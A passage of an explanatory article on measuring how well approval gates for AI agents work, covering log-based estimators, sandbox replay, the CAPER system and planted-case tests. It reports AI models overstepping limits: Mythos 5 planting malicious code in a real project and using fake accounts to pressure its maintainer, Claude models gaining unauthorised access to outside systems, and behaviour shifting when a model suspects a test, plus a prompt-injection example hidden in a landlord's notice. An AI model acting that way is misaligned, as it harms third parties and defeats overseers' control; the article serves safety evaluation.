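An analyst can avoid heavy weights by training a model on the actions with known outcomes to predict harm from an action's features, then averaging its predictions over all the denials. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) calls this the direct method. Its estimates are steady, but they are only as accurate as the model's predictions. A model trained on ordinary pushes to a repository may be badly wrong about force-pushes, and if the gate denies every force-push, the log will contain no outcomes that could reveal the error.

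The doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions and uses the released actions to correct them. Write ŷᵢ for the predicted probability of harm:

H_DR = Σ [ ŷᵢ + rᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / eᵢ ].

Every denial contributes its prediction. Every released action also contributes its prediction error, weighted up to stand for the actions that stayed blocked.

Suppose the model gives each medium-score action in the example a 5% chance of harm. These predictions total 40, and the corrections cancel because 5% of the released actions did harm. Suppose also that its predictions for the 200 high-score actions total 90, with a 90% chance for the released action that did harm and 20% for the released one that didn't. The corrections are 100 × (1 − 0.9) = +10 and 100 × (0 − 0.2) = −20, so the high-score estimate is 80 and the overall total is 120. Each heavily weighted case now moves the result by 10 or 20 instead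 of 100, because the weight of 100 applies only to the difference between its outcome and the prediction.

The name refers to a protection against two kinds of mistake. If the propensities are right, the weighted corrections remove any bias in the predictions, and if the predictions are right, the corrections average zero, so wrong propensities add no bias. Usually both are somewhat off, and Dudík and colleagues show that the remaining bias is then the average product of the two errors. For example, the log might record a 5% chance of release when the real chance was 4%, an error of one-fifth, while the predictions run 10 percentage points too high. Predictions alone would be off by 10 points, and weighting alone by a fifth of the true rate, or 2.8 points if that rate is 14%. The combined estimate would be off by a fifth of 10 points, or 2 points.

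They also tested the three methods on nine public classification data sets. They had the full answer for each example and hid all but one randomly chosen part of it. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method had by far the largest bias. Weighting and the doubly robust estimate were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimate varied less.

An operator who sets the release odds knows the propensities exactly. The doubly robust estimate then stays unbiased even if its model is poor, though a poor model can make the estimate noisier and a good one makes it less noisy. This protection against bias holds only while the gate releases some actions.

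### A gate that never makes exceptions

Most gates deny every action that exceeds a threshold or matches a rule, so the propensity of those actions is zero and the weight 1/eᵢ is undefined. Statisticians say that such data lack overlap, the condition that every kind of action had some chance of being approved and some chance of being denied. Logging more decisions under the same rules doesn't help.

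If such a gate denies 1,000 actions, anywhere from 0 to 1,000 of them could have been harmful, and its log can't narrow that range. A prediction model will still produce an estimate, but it assumes that the denied actions resemble the approved ones, when the gate denied them because they looked different.

The damage carries over to later gates. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) cites a result that a fixed threshold "may condemn future policies to suboptimality", because operators can learn only from the outcomes of what it accepts. In Wei's simplified model, a decision-maker who cares about the long-run average should always keep some chance of acceptance. One who values present results more than future ones should stop accepting, and therefore stop learning, if the estimated success rate falls too low.

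The lack of overlap is less of a problem when the operator only wants to compare two gates. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) observe that cases on which two rules agree often drop out of the comparison. Suppose a proposed gate would approve 50 of the 1,000 actions that the present one denies and would agree with it on everything else. Both gates deny the other 950, so the operator can compare them without knowing how many of those are harmful. The proposed gate would let through between 0 and 50 more harmful actions, and the operator may be able to examine those 50 actions by hand.

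The usefulness of a log also depends on whether the new gate is stricter or looser than the old one. A permissive gate's log contains the outcomes of actions that a stricter gate would have stopped, so an analyst can apply the stricter rule to old runs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out when this is valid for AI agents. If the stricter gate simply ends the run at its first denial, the old log is enough, provided that it records when any harm happened, because the gate would have prevented only the harm that came after the denial. In a test on 300 runs of a coding agent, they could use a log with that timing to certify that harm would occur in at most 6.4% of runs under a stopping gate. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%. A strict gate's log can't be used in the same way to evaluate a looser gate, because it lacks the outcomes of actions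 that only the looser gate would allow.

### Causes that nobody recorded

When a person is the gate, approvals and denials may both be plentiful even for similar actions, but that variation is rarely random. Bottou and colleagues describe a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. The less invasive treatment succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, yet surgery had the higher success rate for small stones and for large ones. Doctors had given the less invasive treatment mostly to patients with small stones, who tend to do well anyway. Analysts could correct for this because the records included the size of the stones.

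An approver's reasons are often missing from the log. Suppose a person decides on 1,000 requests to delete remote branches. For half of them, a colleague has mentioned in conversation that the branches are dead, but the log doesn't include that conversation.

| | Colleague said the branches were dead | No word from anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 500 |
| Approved | 450 | 50 |
| Harmful among the approved | 9 | 10 |
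| Harmful among the denied (never seen) | 1 | 90 |

An analyst who has only the log sees 1,000 similar requests, half of them approved, and 19 harmful outcomes. With a propensity of one-half, each outcome gets a weight of 2, so the analyst estimates that approving everything would have caused 38 harmful deletions. The real number is 110. A prediction model trained on the approvals would predict harm in 3.8% of all requests, which also gives 38. The doubly robust estimate would be 38 too, because it combines the weights and the prediction model, and both lack the same information. This is hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded cause influences both the decision and the outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, make the general point that neither the weights nor the outcome model can correct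 for it.

Random release avoids the problem because a computer's random draw doesn't depend on unrecorded information, such as a conversation with a colleague. An automated gate also has an advantage over a person, because its decision depends only on the input it received, which the operator can store. But storing all of that input takes care, and Namkoong and colleagues note that automated systems at technology firms also rely on information that nobody logs.

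If randomising is impossible, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly the hidden cause affects each decision and calculate the worst case within that limit. Namkoong and colleagues find that this gives useful bounds when the hidden cause affects only one decision, as when a doctor makes an initial judgement and then follows a standard protocol. If it can affect every decision in a sequence, even slight confounding can cause bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

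### Weights over a long run

An agent's run may include dozens of calls, and harm often depends on several of them together. To estimate how whole runs would turn out under another gate, an analyst must weight each run by the product of the ratios for all its calls. If a run reaches its end only because the gate released three calls it would otherwise have denied, each with a 5% chance, its weight is 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000.

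Small differences between gates build up in the same way. Suppose the logged gate approves each of 20 calls with probability 0.6 and a candidate would approve each with probability 0.9. Each approval multiplies the run's weight by 1.5 and each denial multiplies it by 0.25, so a run of 20 approvals has a weight of about 3,300. The usual rule of thumb divides the number of runs by the average squared weight. By that rule, a log of 10,000 runs holds about as much information as 17 runs made under the candidate gate itself.

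Liu, Tang and colleagues named this effect in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) and showed that self-normalising reduces it but does not in general remove the exponential growth. One partial fix is to weight each outcome only by the decisions that came before it. According to *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019), this slows the growth of the variance under some conditions but not others. Liu, Tang and colleagues proposed a more thorough fix, which compares how often each rule reaches a situation and ignores the path that led there. This requires estimating those frequencies, which is hard when the situation is a long transcript that may never recur.

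The weights become extreme for language-model agents. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to rank new versions of agents on four benchmarks using logs from older versions. The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Plain weighting tended to rank the agents backwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.61, and self-normalised weighting essentially returned the outcome of the one run with the largest weight.

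An operator who changes only the gate is much better off than those figures suggest. In that experiment the agent changed, so every word it wrote affected the weight. If the agent stays the same, its probabilities cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so only the calls on which the two gates differ affect the weight.

At Stripe, a fraudster whose card fails will try it again, perhaps ten times, so the attempts are not independent, and an analyst who treats them as independent will get the wrong error bars. Manapat advises making one random draw for the whole checkout session and letting through either all of its payments or none. For an agent, the equivalent is one draw per run. A run released with a 5% chance then has a weight of 20 however many denials it would have met, but the gate is off for the whole run. Releasing a single call and leaving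 the gate on for the rest of the run is safer and also keeps the weight at 20, but it shows only what one exception would lead to under the present gate.

What the agent does after a denial is the hardest part of a run to estimate. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that logs of ungated runs, even with a risk score for every action, can't in general show how well a blocking gate would perform. Its proof describes two systems whose ungated logs look identical, but after a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

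Zhao and colleagues used 7,200 logged runs of a coding agent whose gate approved everything to evaluate two stricter gates, which would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. A gate would pass if harm, meaning a command that broke the sandbox's policy, occurred in no more than 25% of runs and the agent still completed enough of its tasks. From the log alone, the harm rate could be anywhere from 24.4% to 34.5% under the first gate and from 10.0% to 45.1% under the second. Both ranges include 25%, so the log could not show whether either gate met the harm limit. Assuming that every refusal ended the run would have put the first gate's harm rate at 24.45% and let it pass. When the researchers ran that gate live, the agent did harm in 28.8% of runs.

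## Running the action that was not run: replay in a sandbox

That live run showed what 7,200 logged runs could not. The researchers could let the agent do harm because it was working in a sandbox. An operator can often do something similar for a single call through replay, which means restoring the files as they stood before the gate decided, running the denied action in an isolated copy and looking at the result.

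Agents mostly act on files, databases and code, which a computer can copy exactly, so it is often possible to find out what a denied action would have done by running it on a copy. Most fields that study decisions can't do this. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) begins with a patient who dies in hospital. Nobody can know whether another treatment would have saved the patient, because nobody can go back and try it. Similarly, a court can't both detain and release the same defendant.

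A replay shows what one particular command does, which the other methods don't. Incident reviewers can conclude that a denial was sensible without finding out what the command would have done, and an estimate from logs gives a rate for a whole group of denials. Replay also doesn't require random release or any assumption that denied actions resemble approved ones, so it works even if the gate denies every force-push.

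The branch case suits replay because git can copy a repository with its full history. An engineer can copy the server's repository as it stood before the denial, run the delete command on the copy and list the commits (saved changes) that no remaining branch contains. If the list is empty, the command would have lost no commits. If it contains three weeks of somebody's work, the denial kept that work on the server.

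### The five steps of a replay

1. **Snapshot.** Software saves the state of the files and databases before the gate decides. Afterwards is too late, because the agent carries on after a denial and changes them.
2. **Restore.** An engineer loads the snapshot into a container, an isolated environment with its own file system, and checks that the copy is faithful. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, a benchmark for agents on long tasks, record a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) before and after every step. They then replay the run and check that the hashes match.
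3. **Execute.** The container runs the exact command that the gate denied, while other software traces the files it touches and the connections it attempts.
4. **Compare.** The engineer compares the files before and after, and checks the changes against what the user authorised. Another comparison is with what really happened after the denial. If the agent went on to delete the same files by another route, the denial saved nothing.
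5. **Discard.** The engineer deletes the container, so that nothing from the replay reaches the real system.

### How far to run it

An engineer can stop the replay after the denied action or let the agent carry on from the changed state until it finishes the task. Asking a model to predict the result instead of running the action takes fewer resources.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
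|---|---|---|
| Execute one action | Its immediate effects on the copied system | Misses harm that later steps bring about |
| Continue the run | What the agent does next, and how the task ends | The agent may act differently each time |
| Ask a model to predict | What the action would probably do | The model may be wrong, or too unsure to be useful |

A replay that stops after one action can miss failures that come later. Asif and colleagues put 13 models through long conversations, many of them with a user trying to talk the agent into breaking a policy. GPT-4o did something prohibited in 5% of runs when they stopped after one turn, and in 22% when the conversation continued to its end. In a set of 16 runs that ended badly, half of the failures came after turn 11. Agents working for ordinary users will fail less often, but their harm can come just as late.

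An engineer needs to continue a run many times because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The same agent may ask the user a question in one continuation and delete something in the next. Asif and colleagues found that GPT-4o failed in 23% of their test set-ups when they ran each one once, and failed at least once in 42% when they ran each one five times. An engineer who continues a run 20 times and sees no loss can be 95% confident only that the true rate of loss is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 continuations without a loss.

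### Keeping the luck fixed

Sampling many replays shows how a run would usually have ended, but not how this particular run would have ended with the random draws it had. One way to approach that question is to reuse those draws. If the approved and denied branches get the same draws, a difference between them is more likely to come from the gate's decision than from chance.

But approving or denying an action also changes the probabilities of what the agent does next, so someone must decide how to apply an old random draw to the new probabilities. In the earlier imaginary trial of deletions, the chance that a denial had saved work was between roughly 6% and 10%, and where it falls in that range depends on the choice of draws. Suppose that people lose work whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the loss rate for that branch. The chance is about 6% if both branches share one number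 and 10% if each branch gets its own, and the trial's data fit both versions.

Oberst and Sontag deal with cases that have more than two outcomes. They propose a rule called counterfactual stability, which says that the observed outcome may change to another one only if the new branch raises the other outcome's probability by a larger factor. A standard way of drawing random choices, the Gumbel-max method, obeys this rule. For each option i with probability pᵢ, it draws a random number gᵢ from a fixed bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution) and picks the option with the largest value of

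log pᵢ + gᵢ.

To replay a choice, an analyst finds the values of gᵢ consistent with what happened, keeps them, and substitutes the new probabilities.

For example, suppose that an agent was denied a deletion and then finished the task without asking anything. The probabilities here are invented.

| Agent's next step | Probability after a denial | Probability after an approval | Replay with the draws kept |
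|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Finishes the task | 30% | 30% | 77% |
| Deletes more branches | 20% | 50% | 23% |

Approval makes asking less likely, so an agent that didn't ask after the denial wouldn't have asked after an approval. Approval also makes further deletions much more likely, so some of these runs switch to deleting. The 77% is 1/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5), where each term is the larger of an option's two probabilities. This short formula works because finishing is equally likely in both branches. Fresh draws would have given the middle column instead, with further deletions in half of the replays.

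Stability is a plausible assumption, but data can't test it. Fixed draws are also less useful in long transcripts, because once one branch has an extra sentence, the same draw applies to a different word. Oberst and Sontag intend the method for picking out cases for experts to review. They demonstrate it on simulated sepsis patients, pairing each patient's history with the one that a new treatment policy would probably have produced. An operator could likewise use it to find the denials most worth reviewing, and let a reviewer decide whether each one was right.

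### Running every command before deciding

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a system that builds replay into the approval gate. CAPER runs each command in a sandbox, then decides whether to keep the result.

The paper explains the reason with an example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile defines what "clean" does. In one project it deletes the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and the repository's history. A gate that receives only the request and the command gets the same text in both projects.

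CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command with the network off and withholds the output from the agent. Tracing software records every request the command makes to the operating system, which typically produces tens of kilobytes of text. CAPER condenses this into a report of at most 8 KB, covering lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords and other protected data. For small text files, the report includes the lines that changed. A language model then reads the user's task, the history, the command and the report. If it approves the command, CAPER keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent, so the command runs only once. If it denies the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

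Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. The first consists of 682 tasks from the benchmark SABER, in which a reasonable-looking development request leads to harm if the agent carries it out naively. The second, which they built themselves, has 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request, files and command but a tool that does only its job, so denying the twin's command is always wrong.

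| Gate | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Six existing systems | 14.8–21.2% | 35.3–94.1% | 0–15.7% (one never blocks) |
| Claude Code's auto mode, one of the six | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

All the gates in the table supervised the same agent model. Auto mode's classifier ran on the same OpenAI model as CAPER's approver, so the table doesn't show how auto mode performs with Anthropic's own model.

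In one of the dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run "make migrate" to update a database. Auto mode allows the command, which also drops three tables. Under CAPER, the report shows the database shrinking from 32 to 20 KB, and the approver denies the command because it would delete data without a backup. The agent then makes a backup and runs only the migration script.

Removing the report gives the best evidence that it makes the difference. With the full conversation but no report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins and still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. It tended to distrust unfamiliar tools but could not distinguish the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

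The results on hidden harm probably make CAPER look better than it is, however. Every harm in that set is a deleted or overwritten file, which is easy to catch by comparing files before and after. The set also hardly tests authorisation, since an approver that saw the report and the command, but not the user's request, did even better, with 1.0% harm and no twins blocked. SABER is more varied, and CAPER's advantage there is smaller though still large. Wu and colleagues corrected errors in SABER's automatic scoring. Under the original scoring, CAPER's harm rate is 9.0%, against 16.0–23.4% for the other systems.

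CAPER also helps with judging past calls, because a denied command has already run in the sandbox. An operator who keeps the reports can see the effects of denied commands as well as approved ones. The sandbox adds about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a denied one, so the 483 denials in the earlier 1-in-1,000 example would add about 12 minutes. Each snapshot typically adds only 407 bytes to what the container already stores. CAPER deletes the snapshot after the decision, but an operator who wants to replay calls later could keep it.

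### Is a prediction good enough?

Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the observed effects with a model's predictions, based on the command and the files it referred to. With these, only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, which is at least as good as CAPER's 7.8%. But the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, the same share as with no report. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, because the model couldn't read the program's code and so couldn't rule out harm.

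An operator who judges past denials by asking a model whether they stopped something harmful may get the answer that most of them might have. For the twins, that answer would be wrong every time, and running the denied actions in a sandbox would show it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *AGENT-RISK*, tested predictions over longer stretches in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave models the start of a recorded run and asked whether a later action would break a safety rule. Several models caught far fewer of the risky actions beyond the first step. Their overall accuracy sometimes held up because most actions are harmless, so a model that predicts no violation is usually right.

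They then used the predictions in a gate that blocked risky actions and returned them to the agent for revision. In one version, they ran the proposed action in a separate copy instead of using a prediction. The scores below, out of 100, are for Qwen3.5-27B on office-style digital tasks. The safety score falls when an agent uses tools or data outside its role or passes information to the wrong place.

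| Feedback used by the gate and the agent | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| A model's prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| A sandbox execution | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| A prediction with unrelated text as its explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| A prediction with its verdict reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Real execution did no better here than prediction, and violations continued after actions that had passed the test. This is partly because a sandbox test covers one action, from one starting state, against the rules that somebody has written checks for. If one step drafts a report on the user's machine and a later step publishes it with personal details still in it, a test of the first step will find nothing wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues add that the agent's later decisions were not always consistent with the feedback. In one recorded run that used predictions, an agent took a forecast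 of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further.

In the last two rows, nonsense explanations and reversed verdicts raised the safety score, presumably because an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a gate can predict the consequences of actions.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In the hidden-harm tasks, a single command destroys a file, and the damage is visible as soon as the command ends. In the office tasks, whether an action is harmful depends largely on who may see which data, and a list of changed files may not show that. Running the action probably helps most when the harm is immediate and leaves a trace on the copied system.

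### Replaying an incident to learn why the agent did it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used replay after a real incident. In July 2026 it was testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its tests then, and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project by submitting the code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says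 no real-world harm resulted.

The transcripts didn't settle when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and AISI wrote in August that it couldn't yet be certain. If the model believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

AISI's researchers therefore rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

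If the model attacked only because it sincerely thought nobody real was involved, it should have given that answer when asked. The mismatch between its answers and its actions is evidence against this innocent explanation. It isn't conclusive, because a direct question may draw the model's attention to harm that it doesn't consider while working on the task.

Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The same doubt applies to any replay in which the agent continues after the restored call. An agent that notices it is in a copy may behave better than it would have in the original run, or worse if it concludes that nothing it does matters. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour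 as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that has noticed the test deserves less weight.

These replays tested the agent rather than a gate's decision, so they show how the agent might act if run again, but not whether the maintainer would have accepted the code.

### Where the copy stops matching the world

An engineer can copy files into a sandbox but can't copy people, such as the maintainer. In the branch case, a replay can find the lost commits but can't show whether a colleague would have missed them. Somebody could write a program to play the colleague, but its reactions would be predictions and could be wrong.

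Outside services cause similar problems. If an engineer replayed Grigorev's "terraform destroy" in a container with the network off, the command would fail when it tried to reach Amazon. The trace would show an attempted connection and no deleted database. Wu and colleagues suggest sending these requests to a stand-in that records them and returns placeholder answers. The record shows what the agent asked for, but the simulated consequences are only as accurate as the stand-in's imitation of the real service. A stand-in for Amazon would have to simulate the loss of the database's automatic backups along with the database, which Grigorev learned about only afterwards.

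Turning the network off is still the safer choice, because a replay runs actions that a gate flagged as dangerous. But isolation can fail, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

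Some harm comes too late for a replay to catch. A command can schedule a program to run at the next restart, or copy a password into a file that somebody publishes a month later. CAPER's approver has instructions to look for changes that take effect at a later install, build or startup, so it may spot the scheduled program. But it has to infer the harm from the change, because the sandbox stops before the harm happens.

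Other states are hard to repeat. A script may depend on the time of day, a random number or a file that another person was editing. CAPER observes one execution, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool may behave differently the next time. A hostile tool could also check whether it is in a sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs outside one, and neither of their task sets includes such a tool.

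These problems affect some actions much more than others. Replaying a command that reformats local files closely reproduces what the real command would have done, but replaying an email to a customer shows only that the agent would have sent it. A single figure for all replays would hide this difference, so operators should report actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox separately from those whose effects would reach outside it.

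### Does the record allow a replay at all?

Even a command with purely local effects is impossible to replay if nobody saved the state. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a way to score whether a record is good enough. He lists six requirements for rerunning a decision under changed conditions:

- the exact model and version
- the full input to the decision, including tool definitions and any relevant memory
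- the random seed or sampling settings, or stated limits on how much results may vary
- what the monitor saw
- the permissions and policy in force
- enough information to rebuild the environment and the tools' side effects

The decision record that an incident reviewer needs covers what the approver saw and which policy applied. It doesn't include random draws or a copy of the environment, so a reviewer may be able to use it to judge the decision but not to replay the action.

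Solozobov's design gives each record a verdict of possible, degraded or impossible, and lists what is missing. The software he has released is cruder. It checks for an exact model version, a reference to the original run, and notes on policy and replay, but not for the random seed or the rebuilt environment. He reports results for six records, three real and three made up to test the software. None met the requirements, and none of the real ones identified the exact model version.

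That is a small sample, and nobody had prepared the real records for replay. It shows that ordinary logs can lack basic information, but not how often they do. Solozobov also ran no replays, so we don't know whether high-scoring records produce accurate replays. Requirements of this kind can rule out a replay, but they can't guarantee that its result will match reality.

### Checking replays against real outcomes

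An operator can test how well replays match reality by using approved actions, because these have real outcomes to compare against. The operator picks approved calls at random, restores each snapshot, runs the action again in the sandbox and compares the two sets of effects. Some effects will appear only in reality, such as a deleted record on an outside service, and others only in the replay, such as an error caused by the missing network. Counting both kinds of mismatch for each type of action shows the operator which types have replays that can be trusted.

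Almost all approved actions are harmless, however, so this mostly tests whether replays show damage that never happened. It is harder to test whether they miss real damage, because wrong approvals are rare, with only 17 in the earlier 1-in-1,000 example. Even if an operator found all 17 and the replays reproduced the damage every time, replays might still miss up to about 16% of harmful actions. Denied actions may also differ in kind from approved ones. If a gate denies mainly commands that reach outside services, good agreement on local edits is weak evidence that replays of the denied commands are accurate.

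Allowing a random sample of denied actions to run provides a better test of replay for denials. Before a released action runs, the operator replays it in the sandbox and records the predicted effects, then compares them with what happens. If weighted in the usual way, the released actions can represent the other denials. A handful of releases is too few to establish an error rate, but a single mismatch can reveal a service or dependency missing from the sandbox.

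Continued runs need a separate check, because an agent may not behave normally even in a perfect copy of the files. The operator can replay the decision that was actually made and compare the results with what happened. After each of the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer path or stopped to ask. Suppose an engineer restored those moments, denied the same requests and continued each run 50 times. If the agent tried to get around the denial in most replays, something in the copy would be changing its behaviour, and its replays of approvals would be suspect too.

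## Testing the gate with cases whose answer is known in advance

Testers build an action that is dangerous, or one that is harmless and authorised, submit it to the gate and compare the gate's verdict with the answer they fixed beforehand. They don't have to work out an outcome that nobody saw, as they would in an incident review, log estimate or replay of a real call.

Testing is most useful for finding wrong approvals, which are so rare in real traffic that an operator may never find them. A tester can give the gate 100 dangerous actions in an afternoon and count how many it approves. None of the actions has to run, because the gate decides before an action starts. Harmless test cases measure wrong denials in the same way. The tester can also give identical cases to two gates, or to a gate and a person, which is rarely possible with real traffic.

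Tests can also cover actions that the agent has never proposed. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update a standing rent payment. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the notice to redirect a different payment. If the agent ignores the instruction, the run ends well, but the gate is never tested on the attacker's payment, which it might have approved. Sharma and colleagues therefore send such calls directly to the gate. They built 10,471 tests from 97 ordinary tasks, and the correct answer to each test follows from how they built it.

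### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports test human screeners this way. Threat image projection software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who flags the weapon learns at once that it was not real. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

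Real bombs are extremely rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when threats are rare, people are less willing to report one and look at fewer objects before moving on.

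The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months. The share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12%. Someone who approves an agent's actions all day is like the radiologists at work, so a test that packs many dangerous prompts into one session will probably overstate how many that person would catch on the job.

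Planting cases can also change the performance it measures. In the letter-search experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), adding trials with a known target helped people find the rare real ones, raising detection from 68% to 76% in one experiment. But when every added trial contained a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os.

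The fakes may also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from one airport, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and some lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport found 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the screeners would probably find a smaller share of real threats, since odd images are easier to spot. The gap could be large. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites, second-hand, miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners.

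The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because screeners who find more projected weapons also do better on a separate certification test. Similarly, a test with planted cases can rank gates correctly even if it gives the wrong error rate for every one of them.

### One dangerous prompt for each of 1,053 testers

In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported a similar test of people who approve an agent's actions. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment set up for that purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

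The testers caught the command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 137 commands that both caught and the 110 that neither caught don't help to decide whether people or the classifier did better, so the comparison rests on the 806 that only one of them caught. If they were equally good, each would have caught about 403 of these, but the classifier caught 800 and people caught 6. The classifier's lead is 794 out of 1,053, or 75 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points if the trials were independent.

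The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They refused six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed and 15% of those it blocked. Most of the commands they refused were therefore ones the classifier also blocked, and requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Research on rare targets would predict this, since users who see many harmless prompts learn to expect more of them. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, part of the fall could come from testers who click quickly, since they may see more prompts.

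Anthropic reports no harmless planted cases from this study. A gate that denied everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so interpreting the result also requires a rate of wrong denials from another source.

### Does the result apply to people at work?

Anthropic concludes that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles permission prompts. One objection is that the testers were not working on their own code. A developer who could lose two years of work may check prompts more carefully than someone a vendor is paying to finish an exercise.

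The objection about effort has two good replies. First, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, people missed fewer targets when a camera was recording them. Second, the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where they thought patients were waiting for a result, than in the laboratory.

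But developers working in their own code also know things that a tester in an unfamiliar environment can't, such as which database is live and which branches a colleague is using. Radiologists know what a tumour looks like in either setting, so the mammogram study isn't evidence against this part of the objection. The 13.6% may well understate what people would catch in their own projects.

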